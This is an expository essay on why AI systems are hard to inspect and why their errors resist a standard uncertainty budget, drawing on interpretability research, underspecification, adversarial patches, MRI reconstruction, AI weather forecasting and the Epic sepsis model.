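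Some of the labels can mislead. Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts". It contains 128 smaller networks called experts, of which only four work at each step, together with one that always takes part. The name is not evidence that any of them specialises in a subject such as chemistry. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports no obvious division of labour by topic among the experts in an earlier Mistral model. The form of the text seemed to matter more. For example, the indentation in computer code often went to the same expert. The experts in the new model may behave differently.

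She could instead try to check the calculation by hand. Because most of the experts are idle at any step, she can leave out most of the trillion weights. Gerke, in *Large 4*, gives the number of active weights as about 49 billion. If she checks one multiplication for each of them every second, day and night, a single token takes her

49,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,600,000 seconds per year ≈ 1,550 years

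According to news.at, the company's model card gives 52 billion active weights, which raises the estimate to about 1,650 years. Both estimates are too low because they leave out the additions, as well as the multiplications the model uses to compare different parts of the text.

Humphreys attributed this kind of opacity partly to the computer's speed. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but anyone can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The difficulty is the number of steps. If a language model ran slowly enough for a person to watch each step, producing its first token would take much longer than a human lifetime.

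A large enough team could check a model's arithmetic by dividing up the work, as the makers of the French mathematical tables did with their calculations. A million people could check the multiplications for one token in about 14 hours. They would then know that the arithmetic was right, but not why the model produced a 3 where a 2 belonged. Creel similarly argues that a person who has traced every step of a network's response to a single image may still not know how much each unit contributed to the result, or why a different network would have classified the image differently.

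### A network small enough to check

Boge argues that the number of steps is only part of what makes a network hard to understand, because even in a network small enough to inspect completely, it is not clear at first what the individual units are doing. The best-studied example is a network that does a kind of addition.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe a network they trained to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, which is one full turn and 37 more, so the answer is 37. The network was a very small transformer, the design behind most language models, with a little over 200,000 weights. A person who did one multiplication per weight, at one per second without stopping, could finish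 in less than three days.

Nothing about this network was secret, and the researchers who trained it had the skill to analyze it, but they still had to reverse-engineer how it did a sum that a child can do.

They noticed that many of the values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input number increased. They broke these patterns down into waves of different frequencies and found that only a few frequencies mattered. From this they pieced together a method that few people would have thought of. The network assigns each number *a* an angle, much as a clock face assigns an angle to each hour. At frequency *k* the angle is 2π*ka*/113, and the network represents it by its cosine and sine. It then combines the values for the two numbers according to rules from school trigonometry, such as

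cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This gives the angle for the sum. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that angle and the answer's angle. The cosine is highest, at 1, when the two angles match. Adding a full turn to an angle leaves its direction unchanged, so the network gets the remainder without dividing.

A single frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from its neighbours. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The main network in the study used five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

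Nanda's team then tested their account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions worse, while removing the others did not. This supports their account much better than a match with the outputs alone would, because many methods of addition give the same answers.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later trained similar networks on the same task and found that small changes in design could change the method a network used. Some networks used several methods side by side. So a researcher who has worked out how one network operates can't assume that another with the same outputs works the same way.

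Researchers can also disagree about what they have found, even when they can inspect every weight in a network. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) both had this access when they studied small networks trained to combine reorderings of a set of objects, but they reported different algorithms. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024), with the same access, then found structure that both accounts had missed and took a step towards reconciling them.

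Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights appear to use something like the clock method for small sums. What researchers had learned from a toy network carried over to these models, at least for one narrow task. But the researchers could use the mathematics of addition to decide which patterns to look for. It is much less clear what to look for when a model gives a melting point, and there may be no neat procedure to find.

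### Superposition

Most units in the addition network followed a single frequency, which made the network easier to analyze. Units in larger networks often respond to several things that seem unrelated. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units and using each unit for several features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being about metals. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to use superposition when most features are absent most of the time.

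Suppose a network has only two units and has to keep track of three features: whether a text is about metals, whether it is in Welsh, and whether it is a cake recipe. It could represent them like this:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Metals | 1 | 0 |
| Welsh | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cake recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network tests for a feature by multiplying the two units' values by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. For a text about metals, the metals row gives 1 and each of the other rows gives −0.5. If the network sets negative scores to zero, only the metals score remains, which correctly identifies the text. But a researcher who looks only at unit 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the text is in Welsh or is a recipe.

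With this arrangement, the network misses all three features when they occur together, because the values in each column add up to zero. This rarely happens, since few Welsh cake recipes discuss metals.

Researchers can partly undo superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues separated one layer of a small language model, with 512 units, into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Researchers choose roughly how many features to look for, so the number is not a fixed property of the layer. The chemist could inspect her thermometer part by part and say what the bulb does. She cannot inspect a language model unit by unit in the same way, because superposition means that its meaningful parts often do not coincide with its units.

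### The training data

Training determined the weights, so a user might next want to inspect the text Mistral used, but will at best see a summary. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish one, including the internet domains that supplied the most text. A list of domains does not show whether one page among millions contained a misprint about gallium.

Developers have their training text, and a few organisations, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models, publish theirs in full. Nobody can read it all. A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, which would take 5,700 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute, and developers now train large models on many trillions. A computer can search the text quickly, though, so the chemist could look for pages that give 39.8 °C for gallium. Finding such a page would not show that it caused the error, because the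 model might have given the same answer without it.

Someone can read every entry in a dataset and still miss some of its faults. Creel gives the example of programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. These programs often use the number of previous arrests. If the police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same crimes, the estimates will reflect that bias, even though each arrest may be recorded accurately. To find the problem, one has to know how the data were produced, and neither the algorithm nor the code shows this.

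Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. He sees the first as similar to the opacity of complex computer simulations, whose workings are also hard to follow. He thinks the second is new with AI. Scientists who write a simulation supply its equations, so they have at least some idea of what is in it, whereas a network may pick up patterns in its data that nobody has noticed.

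In one of Boge's examples, from particle physics, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) studied a network that learned to tell collisions involving known particles from collisions involving new ones. They suspected that it had learned the masses of short-lived particles that appear along the way, which physicists also use to tell these collisions apart. When they statistically removed the information about those masses from the data, the network failed. This is good evidence of what the network had learned, and they obtained it without following how training had changed the weights. But they could run the test only because they already had a candidate in mind and so knew what information to remove.

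The addition network shows how little of the learning process a developer may see. Nanda's team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but did very badly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose steeply only after thousands more rounds of training, and anyone who watched only the accuracy would have concluded that nothing was happening until then. Because the researchers had worked out the network's trigonometric method, they could measure how much of it was present in the weights at each point. They found that it had been building up gradually long before the accuracy improved.

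Mistral Large 4's developers know the rule by which training adjusts its weights, and they can watch its predictions improve on average. But neither they nor a chemist using the model can tell by inspecting it whether it has stored a melting point for gallium, links gallium loosely to similar metals, or has only picked up which digits tend to follow "melting point".

### A single run

As a last resort, the chemist can look at the run that produced her answer, where she can see her question and the reply. If the company keeps full logs, its developers can also see any standing instructions that the software added to her question, any documents it looked up, and which version of the model it used. With the downloaded weights, she could run a copy of the model herself and record every intermediate value, but she would be recording a different run from the one that produced her answer.

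The difference matters because a run can go wrong even when the algorithm and the code are sound. Creel mentions balloon-borne telescopes that measure radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays strike their electronics and flip bits of data, an error that nobody could find by reading the program. The astronomers use hardware that is less susceptible to these flips and can detect and repair them.

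Language models often give different answers to identical questions, even when developers turn off the random choice of tokens so that the model always picks the most probable one.

This happens because a computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. To save time, a company's servers process several people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service, and it can change the order in which the program adds the numbers for any one request. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost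 equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a language model's answers vary when random choice is switched off. He gave a model from the Chinese company Alibaba the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 in "New York City". Both are correct, but the same variation could also make some answers right and others wrong.

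A user cannot know who else was using the service during her run. The developers could record this, but if they did not, no amount of skill will recover the information, and they may be unable to reproduce the run exactly. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person inspecting the system. An unrecorded run may be a simple example, although better record-keeping would prevent it.

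He showed that developers can remove this source of variation. He rewrote the parts of the software in which the batch size affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new software was slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model it took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that had previously taken 26. The chemist might well accept the delay, since a result she can reproduce is easier to investigate. But if the model's most probable answer to her question is 39.8, software of this kind will give her 39.8 every time, whether or not it is correct.

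## Listing the error sources of an AI system, and why no uncertainty budget results

The chemist's uncertainty budget had three rows, each in degrees, which she combined into one figure for her thermometer reading. A chatbot's errors have no common unit, since one answer gives a melting point and the next summarises a contract. A model with one narrow task is a fairer test of whether her method applies to AI. Suppose an eye clinic uses a neural network that is given a photograph of the retina and returns the probability that the patient has diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The developers trained it on photographs that eye doctors had graded.

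### A budget for the eye clinic

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, sorts the errors of any model, scientific or learned, into four groups: faults in the data, including the labels; a model that describes the world wrongly; approximations used to calculate with the model; and badly chosen values for its free parameters. He leaves out approximation for neural networks because a computer can already run a network as it is, though rounding still belongs on the list. Subdividing these groups for the clinic's network gives seven rows.

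| Source of error | What someone can measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | How many come from each camera, country and stage of disease | How a different mix would have changed this patient's result |
| Labels | How often a second doctor disagrees with the grade | Whether the disagreements follow a pattern that the network has learned |
| Training objective | The score the network reached | Whether a high score requires what the clinic needs |
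| Architecture | The accuracy of a few other designs | How untried designs would have done |
| Random starting point | The spread among copies trained from different starts | The spread on photographs unlike the test photographs |
| Input photograph | The effect of blurring or darkening it on purpose | The effect of changes nobody has tried |
| Numerical precision | How many results change when the computer rounds less | Very little |

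Numerical precision is the easiest row of the uncertainty budget to fill. The developers can measure its effect without understanding the network, by running ten thousand photographs through it twice, once with coarse rounding and once with fine rounding, and counting how many diagnoses change.

Label errors are harder to account for, although researchers have measured how common they are. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues checked the test sets of ten widely used datasets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figure was at least 6%. But the share of wrong labels does not determine the share of wrong outputs. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues showed that a network could learn to read handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy even when they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every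 correct one. Random mistakes in labels largely cancel, as random errors do in repeated thermometer readings. But if all the clinic's graders overlook the same kind of small haemorrhage, the network will probably learn to overlook it too, even if only 1% of the labels are affected.

### Why the rows do not add up

For the chemist, squaring and adding was the last and easiest step. Before it, she had to turn each source into an effect on the result. JCGM's general rule does this with a sensitivity *c* for each source, meaning how much the result changes when that source changes by one unit:

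*u*² = (*c*₁*u*₁)² + (*c*₂*u*₂)² + (*c*₃*u*₃)²

She knew from the stem correction formula how sensitive the result was to the temperature of the exposed mercury column. An error of one degree in that temperature changes the result by 0.00016 × 100 = 0.016 °C, so an uncertainty of 2.5 °C contributes 0.04 °C.

No formula gives the sensitivity of a retinal diagnosis to the mix of cameras in the training data. To measure it, the developers would have to change the mix, retrain the network and compare the results. They could afford this for a retinal network, but retraining a large language model from scratch costs far too much, and each retraining measures the effect of only one change.

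The rule also assumes that the size of one effect does not depend on the others. JCGM extends the rule to errors that rise and fall together, and its supplement replaces the formula with a computer simulation when the effects are not proportional. Both methods still require the chemist to write down how the sources combine to produce the result. The best evidence that the effects depend heavily on one another in a trained network comes from work on a single row, the random starting point.

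### Models with equal test scores

Training usually begins with random weights. Developers set a number called the seed, which determines these weights and other random choices, such as the order of the training examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained ResNet-50, then a standard image-recognition network, 50 times, changing only the seed.

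On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. An uncertainty budget that used the effect of the seed measured on ordinary photographs would therefore have included a figure more than 20 times too small for pixelated ones. The copies' ranking on ordinary photographs was also little help in predicting their ranking on distorted ones.

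Copies with equal scores still labelled many images differently. Two copies chosen at random disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The procedure does not favor any of these models over the others, so an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the user gets.

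They found the same thing in a retinal network much like the clinic's. They made ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from four types of camera that were in the training data and a fifth that was not. The copies differed more on the fifth camera. Its sample was small (287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test), but chance alone would produce so large a difference only about 7 times in 1,000. Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but on the new one, one copy matched clearly better than the other. A clinic that buys one of these two copies and later replaces its camera cannot tell from the original test results which one it has.

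These networks are small and old by the standards of 2026. A larger network in the same study, trained on far more images, lost much less accuracy on distorted pictures. Its copies still varied much more on those pictures than on ordinary ones, so the larger size had not removed the underspecification, at least at that scale.

Underspecification also affects models that scientists write by hand. In one of the study's examples, an epidemiologist has a simple model with two parameters, the rate *β* at which an infected person infects others and the number of days *D* for which that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

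*β* − 1/*D*

so the early case counts fix only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.3 per day, *β* might be 0.5 with *D* at 5 days, or 0.35 with *D* at 20 days. Both pairs fit the first weeks perfectly. But the model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak in one case, and about 58% in the other.

The epidemiologist can find out which pair is right because *D* refers to something outside the model, the time patients stay infectious, which doctors can measure. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and nobody can name a measurement that would determine the right value for any of them. D'Amour's team could only recommend designing tests for the particular behaviour a user needs, which requires someone to think of that behaviour first.

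### Surgical ink and a toaster sticker

Retraining from many seeds would not have exposed another kind of fault, one that improves performance on the training data and that every copy is therefore likely to share. D'Amour's team mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that Julia Winkler and colleagues examined in 2019. Doctors often mark the skin around suspicious moles with surgical ink, so in many collections of medical photographs, ink is a real sign of cancer. A network that uses it scores better on test photographs from the same collection.

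Winkler's team tested the network on images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. It wrongly classed 17 of the harmless moles as melanoma when there was no ink and 58 when there was. When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink and the surrounding skin, it made 3 such mistakes.

The correction was simple once somebody suspected the ink. Until then, the uncertainty budget omitted it, just as the chemist's would have omitted the stem effect if she had never heard of it. She could have predicted that effect from the way mercury expands, whereas nothing in the design of an image-recognition network implies that surgical ink will affect its output. Grote, Genin and Sullivan add in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that, outside clear cases such as marks on medical images, it can be hard to tell whether a pattern the network uses will hold in other settings.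 A faint change in the colour of the retina might be an early sign of disease or a product of one hospital's lamps.

An AI system can make a serious error without biased data or wrong labels. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a printed sticker that made image-recognition networks classify photographs as "toaster". They pasted a patch of pixels into many photographs at random positions, angles and sizes, and repeatedly adjusted its colours to raise the probability that the networks gave to "toaster". In one demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch worked much better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster.

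Brown and colleagues attributed the error to the training objective. Each training photograph has one correct label even if it shows several things, so a network learns to report whichever object stands out most, and the sticker stands out more than any real object. They expected that a system that labels each object separately would report a false toaster but still label the banana correctly. This explanation is plausible, but the single label can't be the whole cause of such errors. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a defence against patches, notes that other researchers have since devised patch attacks on systems that detect separate objects and on systems that label every part of an image.

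People can also make instruments give false readings, for instance by putting a magnet beside a compass. A sailor who knows how a compass works can predict this effect and estimate how strong the magnet must be. The sticker that can make an image classifier report a toaster looks like a swirl of bright colours, and its inventors found it by computer search.

Scorzato thinks it would be hasty to leave the sticker out of a budget for everyday use, though a clinic might reasonably do so because an attacker made it. A company that claims such images are extremely rare among natural ones cannot put a number on the claim, he says, because nobody has a usable description of all the images that might occur. Researchers have also collected unaltered photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence.

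### Inference inside the instrument

Žliobaitė explains why these rows are hard to treat in the usual way. Traditionally, an instrument produced a value, and a scientist then decided which features of the data mattered, which were noise, and what the result implied about the world. A learned instrument does part of this inference before it produces a value. Its training data and objective become part of the measurement procedure, so two systems trained on different data may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. She does not claim that this creates a new type of uncertainty, since scientists have always been uncertain about their assumptions. But they could usually treat the reading as fixed and argue about what followed from it, whereas a learned instrument's reading depends partly on the assumptions.

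Medical scanners are a good test of this argument, because conventional and learned methods can both turn the same measurements into images. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly wave patterns of many different spacings are present in the body, and a computer calculates the picture from these measurements. A full set takes several minutes, so hospitals often skip some measurements, and more than one picture then fits those that remain.

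If a scanner measures the sum of two pixels as 10 but skips the measurement of their difference, the pixels could be 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. A simple conventional method sets the missing difference to zero and returns 5 and 5, which blurs any real edge. A network whose training images contained many sharp edges may return 0 and 10. If the patient's tissue was uniform, the network has added a false edge. Checking the image against the measurements will not reveal the mistake, because 0 and 10 also add up to 10.

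Real scans show the same problem. For the fastMRI challenge of 2020, New York University's medical school and Facebook's AI laboratory assembled 7,299 clinical brain scans and withheld the full measurements for 894. Eight groups submitted 19 entries, which reconstructed images from a quarter or an eighth of the measurements. The organisers compared each result with the image from the full scan, and radiologists ranked the leading entries.

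In 2021, Matthew Muckley and colleagues reported that the best reconstructions were very good, but that some reconstructions contained structures absent from the full scan. One entry, using a quarter of the data, added a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another, using an eighth, added a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft. A sharp vessel in a clean image lacks the blur or heavy noise that would alert a radiologist to a poor image. The team described examples without estimating how often such errors occur, so the results provide no figure for an uncertainty budget.

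Studies disagree on whether conventional methods are more stable than neural networks. In 2020, Vegard Antun and colleagues tested six networks that reconstruct MRI and X-ray images. Tiny changes to the measurements, chosen to do the most harm, produced severe artefacts in the networks' images, while conventional methods handled the same changes well. But in 2021, Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues found that conventional methods were vulnerable too. Both kinds of method lost similar amounts of accuracy on images unlike those they were tuned on. Methods that produced better images overall were also better at recovering small details. Their results favour trained networks for a hospital that wants the most accurate image on average.

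Conventional methods can also produce plausible false structures. When an MRI scan leaves out the finest wave patterns, faint parallel lines appear beside sharp edges, and in the neck such a line can look like a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord. Radiologists know this artefact well, and a scan at higher resolution moves the lines but not a real cavity. The position and spacing of the lines can also be calculated in advance, whereas no comparable rule predicts where a network will add a vessel.

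These cases support a weaker form of Žliobaitė's argument. Conventional reconstruction also contains inference, since someone chose to treat the missing difference as zero. The pulse oximeter does too, since its makers fitted its curve to volunteers and so built in an assumption about skin. A person can state either assumption in a sentence and ask when it fails, whereas the assumptions in a learned reconstruction are spread over its weights and nobody has written them down. Measurement and inference remain partly separable, because a hospital that keeps the raw measurements can still run a conventional method on them and compare the two pictures. This comparison is less useful when the measurements are few, because the conventional picture may then be too blurred to show whether the vessel is real.

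### The assumptions behind an error estimate

Scorzato starts from a problem that affects all of science. Any set of data fits infinitely many models, and these can give different predictions for the next case. To estimate how wrong a prediction might be, a scientist has to decide which alternative models to take seriously. She cannot make this decision from the data alone, however much she collects.

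Scorzato says that people in established sciences broadly agree on the alternatives because good models rest on few assumptions, and much of the evidence for these comes from other fields. The chemist assumes that mercury expands in a known way, which engineers and physicists have tested in many devices besides her thermometer. A deep network takes very little from other sciences. If someone showed that its predictions depended only on a few simple training rules, those rules would be its assumptions. Nobody has shown this, so Scorzato argues that the list must include every detail that might matter, down to the starting weights and the training data. The seed experiments support him on this point.

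He goes through the usual ways of estimating a network's errors and finds that each depends on the same kind of assumption. Statisticians can assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights before training and update these probabilities with the data, but the result depends on the starting probabilities unless there is far more data per weight than most networks have. Training several copies and measuring the spread of their outputs covers only models that the same procedure can produce. Developers can also train a second network to flag the doubtful outputs of the first, but then they must also determine how reliable the second network is.

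Scorzato concedes that the error sources of scientific models and those of networks do not differ fundamentally in kind, though he finds a large difference in degree. He grants that physicists also use the laws of physics to build the devices that test those laws, and that Newton's laws passed every test for two centuries before they failed. He does not think people should reject a network for its complexity when no simpler model does the same job. But he claims that the more complex the assumptions are, the less plausible any estimate of reliability becomes.

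One way to test this claim is to compare the error estimates of a complex learned model and a simpler scientific model on the same events, which is possible in weather forecasting.

### Record-breaking weather

A conventional weather model calculates how air moves by solving equations from physics, with approximations for processes such as cloud formation. The same equations hold at 35 °C and at 45 °C. An AI weather model learns from several decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, so no physical law determines its predictions for conditions hotter than any in that record.

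*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. The researchers divided the globe into small squares and looked for temperatures and wind speeds in 2020 that broke the square's 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could account for many of these. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the most detailed single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

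The AI models mostly did better than HRES across all days, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and noted that the AI models they studied enforce no physical constraints.

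Several teams have since disputed that conclusion. Developers usually train AI weather models to minimize either the average squared error, which leads a model to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, or the average absolute error, which leads it to predict the median. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C, and the record is 39 °C. The mean and the median are both 38 °C, so if the temperature breaks the record, a correct forecast of either one will be 2 °C too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that errors of this kind grow with the margin by which the record is broken, even for a perfect forecast of the average, so the pattern in Zhang's data does not by itself show a failure to extrapolate.

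The result also depends on the choice of score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora under several scores. HRES tended to do best on scores that count only the cases in which a record was broken, but the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

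For example, suppose a model predicts 1 °C below the record and the temperature ends up 1 °C above it. The squared error, counted only when records fall, is 4. If the model predicts 1 °C above the record and the temperature stays 1 °C below, this score ignores the mistake. Under one of the study's alternative scores, the penalty is 1 for the missed record and 3 for the false alarm. The AI models mostly missed records, while HRES more often predicted records that did not happen, so HRES did better on the first score and the AI models did better on the second. Zhang's earlier study had partly addressed this objection by checking cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. In a separate comparison, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) first adjusted each model's forecasts statistically and found that GraphCast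 generally did better than HRES on monthly records.

Forecasts that give probabilities avoid some of these difficulties. A weather service makes them by running a model many times with small variations, producing an ensemble of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the share was between 9% and 21%, depending on the system and forecast length.

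They also compared the number of records that occurred with the number that the forecasts implied. Three days ahead, 148 records occurred for every 100 expected from the physics ensemble, and about 97 for every 100 expected from WeatherNext 2. Weather services usually correct the physics ensemble statistically before they publish a forecast. After one standard correction, it missed no more records than the AI ensembles did, but it predicted too many, and only 72 occurred for every 100 expected.

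These results count against a strong reading of Scorzato's argument. The AI ensembles rest on far more complex assumptions than the physics ensemble, yet their stated uncertainties for record heat were much more accurate. Wessel's team found this by comparing a year of forecasts with what happened. The test does not show that anyone could have known it beforehand, and the team can't infer from it how the next version of the model will behave.

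It is also uncertain how far outside its training range each system was. Wessel's team defined records relative to the years up to 2017. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021, so its training data may have included some of the "record" temperatures in the same places. The models also train on data from the whole globe, and a temperature that is new for one grid square may be common in another. Zhang's team mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

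Van Velthoven's team reduced the first problem by defining records with data up to 2021 and setting thresholds further and further beyond them. All four AI ensembles had trained only on data from that period. They outperformed the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every threshold and forecast length, and their advantage on heat grew as the threshold rose. For wind, their advantage shrank at higher thresholds and in longer forecasts.

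The two ensemble studies disagree about the physics ensemble's errors. Wessel's team found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven's team found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. The teams used different grids and different reference data for the weather that occurred. Van Velthoven's team also compared older AI models with HRES and found that changing only the reference data could reverse their ranking. The estimated error of a temperature forecast can therefore depend on which reconstruction of past weather the researchers treat as true, even though temperature has an agreed unit and a long record of measurements.

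## Detecting errors from the outputs alone

The eye clinic can count its retinal network's mistakes even though it cannot add up the network's sources of error. Its staff run the network on photographs that eye doctors have already graded and compare its answers with the doctors' grades. This requires no access to the weights and works for any system whose answers someone can mark.

### A thousand cases without an error

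Suppose the network grades 1,000 photographs and makes no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero, since a network that errs once in 5,000 cases would pass this test about four times out of five. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with an error-free test is the one that would give a network a 5% chance of passing. For a test of *n* cases, this rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for series of more than 30 cases, to surgeons who had reported a series of operations without complications. For 1,000 error-free cases, the upper bound is 0.3%. A network with a higher error rate would have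 passed the test less than 5% of the time.

A clinic that screens 2,000 patients a year might accept this bound, since it allows about six wrong results. For a chatbot that answers a million questions a day, it allows 3,000 wrong answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million clean cases, each with a known right answer. The chemist needed far fewer checks. She could work out her thermometer's error at 100 °C from one reading in ice, because she knew that a change in the bulb shifts the whole scale. The clinic knows nothing comparable about its network, so a correct result on one photograph only adds one to the count of clean cases.

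The bound also depends on how the clinic chose its photographs. If the 1,000 photographs come from 100 patients, and the network tends to get either all or none of a patient's photographs right, the clinic has in effect tested about 100 cases, and the bound is 3%.

Grote and colleagues point out that developers can use a test set only once if they want a guarantee of this kind. If they use it to choose between models, the winner's score will be too high. Suppose they test 20 networks on 200 photographs, each network has a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The best of the 20 will typically score about 94%.

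Developers can decide how often to use a test set, but they have much less control over where customers use the system. The bound assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will be used on, and a large test does not make this true.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and is often fatal. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. With so many cases, chance is very unlikely to have distorted the result. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

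Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

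Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign in different ways, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by relying on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors want a warning before they suspect anything, so the Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis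 was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about the definition of sepsis and its timing.

This model was opaque mainly because Epic kept it private. It was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and an expert with access could have seen that antibiotics raised the score. Outsiders had only the outputs, and the results of their tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

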